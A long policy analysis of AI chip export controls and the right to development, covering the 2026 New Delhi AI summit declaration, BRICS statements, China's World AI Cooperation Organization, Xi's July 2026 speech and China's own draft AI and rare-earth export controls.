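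India's own plans need a great many chips. Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, two officials working on the government's IndiaAI Mission, argued in an opinion article that wider access to compute would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. The American caps would have frustrated this ambition, which India and China share.

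At its summit in February 2026, India announced voluntary commitments on access to advanced AI. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes them as a partnership between global and Indian AI companies. The minister responsible named sovereignty, democratisation and scale as the three principles of India's strategy. EnterpriseAM reported $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure in India and interpreted the summit as an offer to help developing countries build their own technology "instead of just consuming US technologies".

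Those aims are in tension. Data centres in India give the government more control over who uses them and for what, but for now their best chips are likely to be American. In a study of the summit, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) titled their chapter on Indian compute "Strategic Leverage Over Sovereignty Moonshots?". A country in this position might use its market, engineers and land to bargain for better terms from foreign suppliers instead of trying to make everything itself.

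India does not need China to have the same access for such a bargain to work. It competes with China for investment and has long-standing border disputes with it, so controls that hold back Chinese companies may even suit India as long as its own orders go through. India can get most of what it wants from an exemption, while China's argument requires a general principle that no state may withhold the technology.

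### The New Delhi Declaration

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first held in a developing country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the series' focus shifted from catastrophic risks at the first summit to the spread of AI and its uses for development at the fourth. If a broad group of states were ready to criticise chip controls as a development problem, the summit would have been a natural place to do it.

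In the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the participants recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They said that "all countries" would need these resources to build and use AI for their own people. The term "AI resources" is vaguer than the "critical components" in the BRICS statement. It could mean chips, but it could also mean data, finished models or rented computing time.

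The New Delhi Declaration does not mention a right to development, export controls, coercive measures or technology transfer. It comes closest to discussing trade restrictions when it says that "removing structural barriers" to AI research infrastructure can help science. The participants also promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", which protects a government that wants to control its exports as much as one that wants to build its own AI.

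The main offer on access in the New Delhi Declaration was a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* quotes the charter's aim as promoting "affordable access to foundational AI resources". The participants only "take note" of the charter and call it "voluntary and non-binding". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short declaration. The participants also specified that the charter respects national laws, which include US export law.

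The New Delhi Declaration's section on safety covers less than the one in the BRICS statement. The participants supported "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. They did not mention long-term risks, human control or AGI. China's Initiative had called for risk-based testing and human control, so on safety the declaration is further from China's position than the BRICS statement is.

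It is not clear who wanted the text to be this mild. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of 10 February that differs from the final version only in small corrections, so any dispute over stronger wording on access or safety had ended before the leaders arrived.

### Who endorsed it

The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by May, according to the Free Press Journal. The Indian ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

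Their agreement is informative mostly because it required so little of them. American officials joined China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, all of which face American limits on chips, in endorsing a sentence about enabling "all countries" to develop AI. The Americans presumably did not think they were promising to lift those limits, and China's endorsement does not mean that it accepts them.

All the BRICS countries except South Africa endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Several BRICS partner countries did not, including Nigeria, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it. The European Union also endorsed it, but the African Union did not.

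The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that about 118 countries attended the summit, so more than two dozen took part without endorsing the declaration. Some may have found it too weak on access, and others may not have finished their internal approvals. Malaysia had more at stake in the chip rules than almost any other developing country, but its missing signature does not show what it thought of them.

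### A shared complaint about access

The two texts show wide agreement that access to AI is unequal and that poorer countries should be able to develop it as well as buy it. In a joint statement, the BRICS Science Academies (2026) also wrote that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". A government can accept this and still blame high prices, weak electricity grids, a lack of engineers or the market power of large companies. To support China's view, it would also have to hold that American export controls are an important cause and that Washington has no right to impose them, and neither the BRICS statement of 2025 nor the New Delhi Declaration contains those claims.

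Some governments may agree with China privately without saying so in a negotiated text, and those that buy American chips have a reason to keep quiet. They also have a practical alternative to taking sides. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* points out that many countries do not belong neatly to a geopolitical bloc but share needs such as more computing power. It recommends coalitions based on those needs, including one for access to cloud services and compute. A country could join such a coalition, and also WAICO, China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, without giving an opinion on US licensing.

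BRICS had not moved much closer to China's position by late 2026. Its foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in May because they differed over the war in Iran, so India issued *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) instead. It repeats the Rio sentence on coercive measures and the right to development almost word for word, and commits the ministers to carrying out the 2025 AI statement. But it supports technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", the same condition that had made the 2024 UN resolution less useful to China.

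In September the BRICS leaders adopted a New Delhi Declaration separate from the AI summit's. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reported that they saw "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and development. In the Chinese version that Xinhua published, they again objected to tariffs, non-tariff measures and protectionism disguised as environmental policy, and again did not mention national security as a pretext for protectionism. China will chair the group in 2027 and can propose adding national security, but it will need the agreement of India, Brazil and the Emirates, which all have reasons to stay on good terms with American chip suppliers.

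## The World AI Cooperation Organization and what China offers

From 2024 China put together its own programme for developing countries without waiting for the rest of BRICS to agree with it. The programme consists of two action plans, a set of pledges and an international organisation based in Shanghai. It is also a way to test the complaint about chips, because if a lack of computing power is what holds developing countries back, one would expect China to offer them some.

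### The action plans of 2024 and 2025

China published the first plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, in September 2024, less than three months after the UN adopted a Chinese resolution on the same subject. It also joined Zambia in promoting capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York. According to Caixin Global, the English-language arm of a Chinese business magazine, work on a new international organisation for AI sped up afterwards.

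Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual technology fair and political meeting in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he presented it as a way to make AI development more open and equitable. He also warned against an AI monopoly.

That warning is missing from the second plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), which the conference published the same day. Its thirteen points are mostly about building things. The fourth calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and "intelligent computing power", and for helping the Global South truly get access to AI. This is a clearer reference to compute than anything in the 2023 Initiative or the 2024 UN resolution. The twelfth encourages "leading countries in AI" to work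 with developing countries on infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and events that match suppliers with buyers. China is one of those leading countries, so the request applies to it as much as to the United States.

The document is much milder about restrictions than China's 2023 Initiative. It calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" without identifying any, and it mentions chips only once, in a passage on saving energy.

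In the fifth point, they supported "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". Limiting this to "non-sensitive" technology is a significant concession, because Washington also lets most such technology flow, and BIS's whole case is that the best AI chips are sensitive. If China accepts that some technology is too sensitive to share freely, the dispute is about who decides which technology that is.

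### The WAICO agreement

China spent the next year gathering support. Xi promoted the organisation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025, and Chinese officials were still inviting other countries to join in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

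*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists three objectives for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): more international cooperation, wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI. According to RCC, WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, ensure that different systems work together, and support open-source AI.

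None of those functions would give a member computing power. Common standards could help a poor country by making it easier to change suppliers, although standards built around Chinese products might make it harder. The objective of wider access is closest to China's complaint and is broad enough to include chips, but a member that wanted chips would still need a promise from a government or company with some to spare.

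According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute says that WAICO has a dedicated fund for training and for "computing infrastructure in developing countries". Such a fund could meet much of the demand for compute. However, neither the foreign ministry nor RCC mentioned a fund when describing the agreement, and Xi did not announce one the next day, although he had good reason to. Until someone explains who will pay into the fund and how much, it is safer to regard it as an aspiration.

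### Who joined, and how far WAICO has got

Apart from China, the first signatories were ten African countries, twelve Asian ones, and Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The African signatories included Ethiopia and Cameroon, and the Asian ones included Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Neither the United States nor any EU country signed.

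Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, as the ministry announced in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38.

Brazil and Indonesia were willing to join WAICO, although neither had co-sponsored China's 2021 resolution on export controls. This suggests that China can win support for cooperation on AI more easily than for its complaint about export controls. Their signatures do not show that they now share that complaint, since WAICO's published aims do not mention export controls. A Chinese supplier of chips would make a real difference to some other members. Russia, Iran and Cuba cannot normally buy the best American chips, and companies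 in Kazakhstan have needed a US licence for them since 2023.

The organisation has 38 members, far fewer than the roughly 140 states that sponsored the 2024 resolution. But joining an organisation usually takes more work and money than sponsoring a resolution, so the lower number is not necessarily a failure.

WAICO is also outside the UN system, as Caixin Global points out. In the 2023 Initiative, China had supported discussing an international AI institution "within the United Nations framework". Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, which is a little awkward for China too, because it is one of those countries.

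China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later Guo said that China was the first country to do so and would now press ahead with setting up the organisation, according to Xinhua. A commentator in the state newspaper Economic Daily contrasted this process, which took less than four months, with the slow pace of AI governance elsewhere, in which developing countries are badly under-represented. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported. WAICO was therefore still being approved and set up in late 2026, so it is too early to judge it by results.

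### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the conference in person the day after the signing. His speech, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, did not name the chip controls or the right to development, although it was an obvious opportunity to connect them with WAICO. He also did not mention computing power or export controls, and he referred to the United States only as the place where young scholars proposed the concept of AI seventy years ago.

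He came closest to addressing the chip dispute when he criticised "overstretching the national security concept" and objected to any country putting its own security above everyone else's. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, identified overstretching as a longstanding Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

The objection to ranking security this way is harder to apply to chips. Every government puts its own security first, and controlling exports is one way of doing so. Xi may have meant that a country should not make itself safer by making others less safe. Chip controls could make China less safe, since they are meant to hold back its armed forces. It is less clear how they make Laos or Togo less secure. Those countries might lose growth or the chance to build an AI industry, but those losses would harm their development rather than their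 security.

Elsewhere in the speech, Xi said that countries should help the Global South build capacity in order to close the digital divide and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The word "new" implies an older injustice. He had begun the speech with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he may have been thinking of earlier technologies that made some countries rich long before others.

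"Injustice" is a stronger word than "divide", the usual UN term, because it normally implies that somebody is at fault. Yet Xi did not accuse anyone, and he proposed assistance as the remedy. On this wording, a rich country could commit the injustice by neglecting poor countries as well as by refusing to sell to them, so China would have a duty to help, as would the United States.

### Human control in the same speech

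The sentence about overstretching security ends a paragraph about the dangers of AI, in which Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of the speech, he also asked governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research centre in Berlin, identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short responses to the conference, she doubted that he meant quite what AI safety researchers mean by the term. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

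Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noticed that Xi gave safety more prominence than Chinese leaders usually do. She connected this with the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as distant, but a country close to the lead has to show other governments that it takes those dangers seriously. She left open whether the shift was sincere or opportunistic.

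Xi has publicly accepted part of the safety concern behind chip controls, but he disagrees about the remedy. The measures he listed would govern AI among those who already have it, and none would prevent anyone from getting it.

### A reported submission to the UN

The Zhongjiao institute attributes a much more direct argument to China. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese submission to the UN asserted that "development rights are a fundamental human right in the digital era" and that a few developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. This argument would come close to making the missing connection between the 1986 Declaration and AI.

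The claim needs a better source, because the summary is weak evidence for the exact wording of a diplomatic text. It gives no title, date or document number for the submission. It also dates *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI action plan, to July 2026, a year late, and attributes to the plan controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold comes from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS later withdrew.

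China may well have submitted something similar. Its officials have called development a primary human right since at least the 2016 white paper, and in October 2026 Sun Lei spoke of the AI divide and the right to development in the same speech. But even if the report is accurate, the wording is ambiguous. Calling development a fundamental right "in the digital era" could mean simply that the old right still applies, or that people now have a right to AI, or to the machines that run it. A government could accept the first without accepting the others.

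### What China pledged

Xi announced in his speech that China would do three things for developing countries over five years: provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional groups, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system. The groups are the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, BRICS, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia.

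The training pledge is modest. Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year for the whole developing world. If China divided them equally among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77, each country would get

5,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 38 places,

or fewer than eight a year. A small country with a handful of AI specialists would notice eight more. India or Brazil would not. The figure also combines training with seminars, and a week-long seminar does not produce an engineer.

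The weather system may be the most valuable of the three for the people it reaches, because reliable flood and storm warnings save lives even in countries that have not built an AI industry. The system is a finished Chinese product, so recipients would use AI that others had developed, much as they would in the regional centres, which are for "application".

In the 2023 Initiative, China said all countries have an equal right "to develop and use AI", but its 2026 pledges are nearly all about use. That is a reasonable priority for countries with few engineers and unreliable electricity. However, Chinese officials had condemned the Diffusion Rule, which would have left most countries in much the same position, able to use AI but not to develop advanced systems. Training could eventually help some of them build advanced AI, but eight places a year are probably too few.

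### The demand for computing power

Other leaders at the conference asked for more than this. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global. Guterres called for affordable computing. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said AI governance had to cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors. He offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.

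The Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, mainly wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking rather than hardware. He welcomed China's participation in an intelligence-sharing platform that Thailand runs.

None of Xi's three pledges includes chips or data centres, but China has discussed both with individual countries, including Brazil. In May 2025, during a visit by President Lula, the two governments signed a memorandum on AI that included infrastructure among at least five areas for cooperation, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). In April 2026, Brazil's science ministry and its state data-processing company signed an agreement with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, to jointly develop technology for the Brazilian state. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support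 State Capacity* (2026) reports that the minister wanted to ensure that Brazil received the know-how as well. Forum Macao adds that by July the two countries were also discussing cloud computing and semiconductors.

The iFlytek agreement comes closer than anything in Xi's speech to the technology transfer that developing countries have requested at the UN for decades. But the memorandum and the round of talks are promises to cooperate and, as these outlets describe them, do not commit China to a specific number of chips or a date for a data centre.

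Huawei used the conference to show its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system. It would be a natural product for China to offer WAICO members, but Huawei could not make enough chips to supply both China and many other countries. The United States has far more to bargain with. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported around the time of the signing that Washington had relaxed its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. A government that wants a large data centre soon may get more by giving Washington something in return for looser chip curbs than by joining WAICO.

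### What open models can replace

China's most substantial contribution may be that its companies let anyone download many of their best models, a practice Xi encouraged but did not include among the pledges. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference and described it as the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Guterres praised such models, and Ng and Chan note that they appeal to developing countries partly because they often cost less than American ones.

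Running a free model still takes chips. If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need at least

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

to load the model, and more to serve many people at once. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's estimate for a full country cap, 35 H100s would cost $875,000. Many universities in poor countries could not afford that, but a government ministry might.

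For most countries, US export rules would not be the main obstacle to such a purchase. Even the Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have allowed an ordinary buyer in a capped country 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, enough to load 48 copies of Kimi K3. The controls would be a serious obstacle for embargoed countries and for any government that wanted to train its own model like Kimi K3. Most of the Global South can take up China's best offer without any change in US policy, as long as it has the money and electricity.

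### Influence, dependence and trust

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing defended this emphasis on practical uses in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), arguing that health care, farming and disaster prevention are often more urgent for the Global South than debates about the most advanced models. Guterres's account of the poorest countries supports her argument, since their shortages of electricity and trained staff are more basic than their shortage of processors.

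Xiao was also more direct about hardware than Xi. She listed "export controls on advanced chips" among the barriers creating new digital divides, along with limits on access to computing and laws that require companies to store data within a country. She granted that every country has legitimate security concerns but objected to "excessive" fragmentation. This position is easier to defend than a general right to buy chips because it allows some controls. Her list also exposes China to criticism, since China has strict data-storage rules of its own.

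Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, who was more suspicious of the motives, described WAICO as a way to compete with the United States over the rules and to move the Global South onto China's AI "stack", meaning its chips, models and software. A country that trains its officials on Chinese systems and builds its services around Chinese models may later find it expensive to switch. The same is true of American systems, and the Biden White House had openly wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". For a developing country, the practical question is whether WAICO gives it a second supplier or makes it more dependent on one.

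Schaefer nonetheless thought China's offer was more attractive than most of its earlier attempts to found technology organisations. Many governments cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules set by institutions they did not help build. She wanted a broader range of countries to join before she would call WAICO a success.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate AI supply chains among partners. Pax Silica's signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, the Philippines and India. The comparison shows a weakness in what China has built so far, because Pax Silica deals with hardware supply, while the functions RCC lists for WAICO concern standards and software.

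Some Chinese scholars describe the hardware problem as one of security. In a Fudan University report on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues (2026) classify industrial upgrading as a development need and escape from developed countries' technological restrictions as a security need. This is probably a more candid account of China's own interest than the language of development, and Russia and Iran share that interest. The security argument is less relevant to a country such as Togo, which has no comparable rivalry with Washington.

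Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought that American officials would be wrong to dismiss Xi's language. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory and have reason to fear exclusion, so an offer to protect them from it carries weight. But she found China's claim to be a developing country increasingly strained, and doubted that Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its own political preferences. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models, a form of technological independence that Beijing would be unlikely to welcome.

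It is also unclear how long the models will stay free. Schaefer pointed out that larger models cost more to train, which gives Chinese companies a reason to start charging for them. She added that more powerful models are more dangerous to release. Still, she took Xi's support for open source as a sign that China was not ready to give it up yet. Arcesati, however, cited media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models because it feared what they could do or because it wanted to keep its know-how in the country.

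## China's own limits on technology exports

On 16 October 2026, three weeks before China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement, the commerce ministry proposed new controls on exports of Chinese AI technology. Chinese diplomats had told other governments for five years not to withhold technology from developing countries, so critics could now ask whether China follows its own advice.

### The draft controls of October 2026

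China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to it. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

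China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. In AI, for example, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the ban would cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code, while technology that helps to find software flaws would need a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work. The technologies that would need a licence include some methods of designing AI chips.

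For most large models, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests, any one of which would make a licence necessary: the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten best in the world.

The ministry's wide exemptions cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so Moonshot would not need a licence for Kimi K3. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. These interfaces let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. The restrictions would therefore mainly affect closed models that someone wants to install abroad. One possible example is ERNIE 5.0, a model with more than 2 trillion parameters from the Chinese search company Baidu.

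A health ministry in Nairobi, for example, could use ERNIE through an interface without a Chinese licence, but Baidu would need one to install the model on the ministry's own servers. A government that wanted to keep its data in the country, or feared losing access to the model, would prefer its own servers. It could install Kimi K3 instead if it could afford the chips.

The two ministries began monitoring these exports at once. Since 16 October, a company has had to register with MOFCOM before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers deals already under way. The announcement requires companies to inform the ministry but does not mention approval. Public comment closed on 15 November. By early December the ministry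 appeared not to have published a final catalogue, so the registration requirement still applied and the licensing rules were still a draft.

### The ministry's reasons

MOFCOM's spokesperson said terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups might use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that restricting exports would help keep AI under human control. This is plausible. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had made Beijing worry about cyberattacks. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that China and the United States were also making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Few governments would object to controls on tools that write malware.

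Other parts of the draft look more like industrial policy. A model ranked tenth in the world would need a licence, while one ranked eleventh might not, even though it could be just as dangerous. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Both choices make sense if the aim is to protect a lead, but they could also serve safety, since a government gains little by controlling technology that is already widely available.

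Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The regulators probably cared more about an American rival getting the technology than about misuse. Cui Fan, a trade law professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue was meant to protect China's "economic and technological rights and interests".

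MOFCOM justifies the solar entries by saying that the technology has uses in space, defence and drones. American officials make the same kind of argument about chips, where it is arguably stronger, but Chinese officials call it overstretching national security.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China's controls on rare earths reached much further. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, and had required licences to export seven of them since April 2025. On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM announced controls on foreign-made rare-earth goods. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, describes these as China's first detailed controls on such goods.

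Under one of these rules, a manufacturer outside China would need a Chinese licence to ship certain magnets to another country if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. For a Vietnamese factory with a $10,000 order, the threshold would be

$10,000 × 0.001 = $10

of Chinese material. MOFCOM also claimed control over goods that foreigners made with Chinese rare-earth technology. This was the "long-arm jurisdiction" that Chinese officials had condemned in the American chip rules.

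According to *China's new export control regulations*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, American rules that kept Dutch and Japanese companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China inspired the Chinese government to write its own version. The Chinese regulations differ in saying only that MOFCOM "may" require a licence for such foreign-made goods, which lets the ministry be lenient but also play favourites. *China's new restriction on rare earths*, from the same newsletter, reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, was preparing for disruption.

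A second rule issued the same day, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号* (2025), matters more for the right to development. It required a licence to export technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets from them, and for assembling, repairing or upgrading the production lines. Even uncontrolled goods and services needed a licence if the supplier knew that they would substantially help such work abroad. The rule applied to Chinese citizens as well as companies, so a Chinese engineer would have needed permission to help a Malaysian refinery improve its equipment. MOFCOM said the rule was meant to protect "national security and interests". A developing country that wanted to refine its own ore instead of shipping it to China would have had a fairly good complaint under the reading of the right that Chinese diplomats promote.

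The rules were also part of a dispute with Washington. On 29 September, BIS had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a half stake. Cui starts his account in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* with this American rule and notes that China's announcements followed ten days later. A MOFCOM spokesperson presented the controls as a response to both that rule and the risk of diversion, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

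After Xi and Trump met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The 0.1 per cent test had not yet taken effect, so third countries faced the threat of it more than its effects. But if China was using rare earths to make the United States change its policy, it came closer to economic coercion under Article 14 of the draft covenant than a country does by simply refusing to sell a chip. The dispute between the two governments would also have harmed manufacturers in Vietnam or Malaysia.

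### "Pulling up the ladder"

At a foreign ministry briefing on 9 September 2026, a Xinhua reporter asked Mao Ning about "recent comments" that China was "pulling up the ladder" on the rest of the Global South. The charge is that China used foreign technology to industrialise and now makes it harder for poorer countries to do the same. The reporter did not say who had made the comments.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that China "never pulls up the ladder from any country" and had long been building ladders for others (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). She cited infrastructure projects, affordable industrial equipment, shared expertise and tariff-free access to the Chinese market. She also said the charge had "zero resonance" in the Global South, but gave no evidence.

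Cheap equipment does help poor countries to industrialise, so her answer is partly right. But she did not mention export controls, and selling a country solar panels or batteries is different from letting it license the newest way to make them. In July 2025 the ministry had added a technology for making battery cathodes to the restricted list, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported. The October 2026 draft likewise leaves out most products made with the listed technologies, so other countries can buy Chinese products more easily than they can learn to make them.

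An anonymous solar executive described the approach to Global Times as "fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones". American officials could describe their 2022 chip rule in much the same way, since it left China free to buy less powerful chips.

### How far China's reply succeeds

Under the broadest form of China's argument, no state may withhold technology another country needs to develop. China's own export limits would break that rule too. This does not show that the American controls are justified, because both governments could be wrong.

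Chinese officials can defend the narrower principle that export controls are acceptable if they cover few items, treat countries alike and prevent real misuse. They have said that the October draft meets all three conditions. The principle also fits China's earlier texts, since China objected only to "undue" restrictions in the 2021 UN resolution and asked only for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology in the 2025 action plan.

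The draft is narrower than the most similar American rule, the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Like the draft, that rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempted open models. But MOFCOM, unlike BIS, has not proposed country caps, and it plans automatic licences for several kinds of export, including technology for data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. MOFCOM condemned the Diffusion Rule on the day it came out, saying that it would severely damage companies worldwide, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025).

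The two rules are more alike in their reasoning than in their effects. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports BIS's argument that sending advanced models anywhere abroad, even to allies, made countries of concern more likely to obtain them. MOFCOM also worries that technology will spread from the first buyer to someone dangerous. But a country refused a Chinese model can often use an American one or download an open one, while a country refused Nvidia's best chips has few alternatives. China's rule therefore does less harm, though this is due as much to what each country has to withhold as to restraint. China's controls on rare earths, where it has the stronger position, were not narrow.

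The draft contains nothing like BIS's country groups, and MOFCOM's spokesperson said that it was not aimed at any country. But the spokesperson also promised easier exports among WAICO members for capacity-building and technology sharing. Countries outside WAICO would get less favourable treatment, much as countries outside the American list of exempt allies would have under the Diffusion Rule. The inequality would be milder, though, because it is easier to join WAICO than to get on the American list.

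Other Chinese controls do single out countries. A 2024 announcement tightened controls on dual-use exports to the United States, and MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 年 72 号* (2025) suspended part of it only until 27 November 2026. In August 2026 China tightened exports of drone-related goods to the United States in retaliation for American restrictions, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that studies trade controls. In June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese entities, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, on its control list for helping to strengthen Japan's military.

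These targets are in rich countries, so the measures do little to support the charge about the ladder. The Japanese case is still awkward for China, because MOFCOM refused goods to particular buyers on the grounds that they might strengthen a rival's armed forces, which is also the main reason BIS gives for refusing chips to China. The remaining disagreement is about breadth, since China listed 20 entities while the United States restricted a whole country's access to the best chips.

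The two governments' reasons differ in some respects. BIS named human rights abuses among its reasons in 2022, but MOFCOM did not make a buyer's human rights record a ground for refusing to allow exports of AI technology. MOFCOM cited the risk of AI escaping human control, which is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than BIS's military reasons are.

### Taiwan's curbs on South Africa

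In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on exporting 47 categories of goods, including semiconductors, to South Africa. South Africa had tried to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it out of Pretoria. Taiwan cited national security, gave 60 days' notice and asked for talks, then suspended the restrictions within days. The case fitted China's argument unusually well because a richer government was threatening to withhold chips from a developing country to change its policy.

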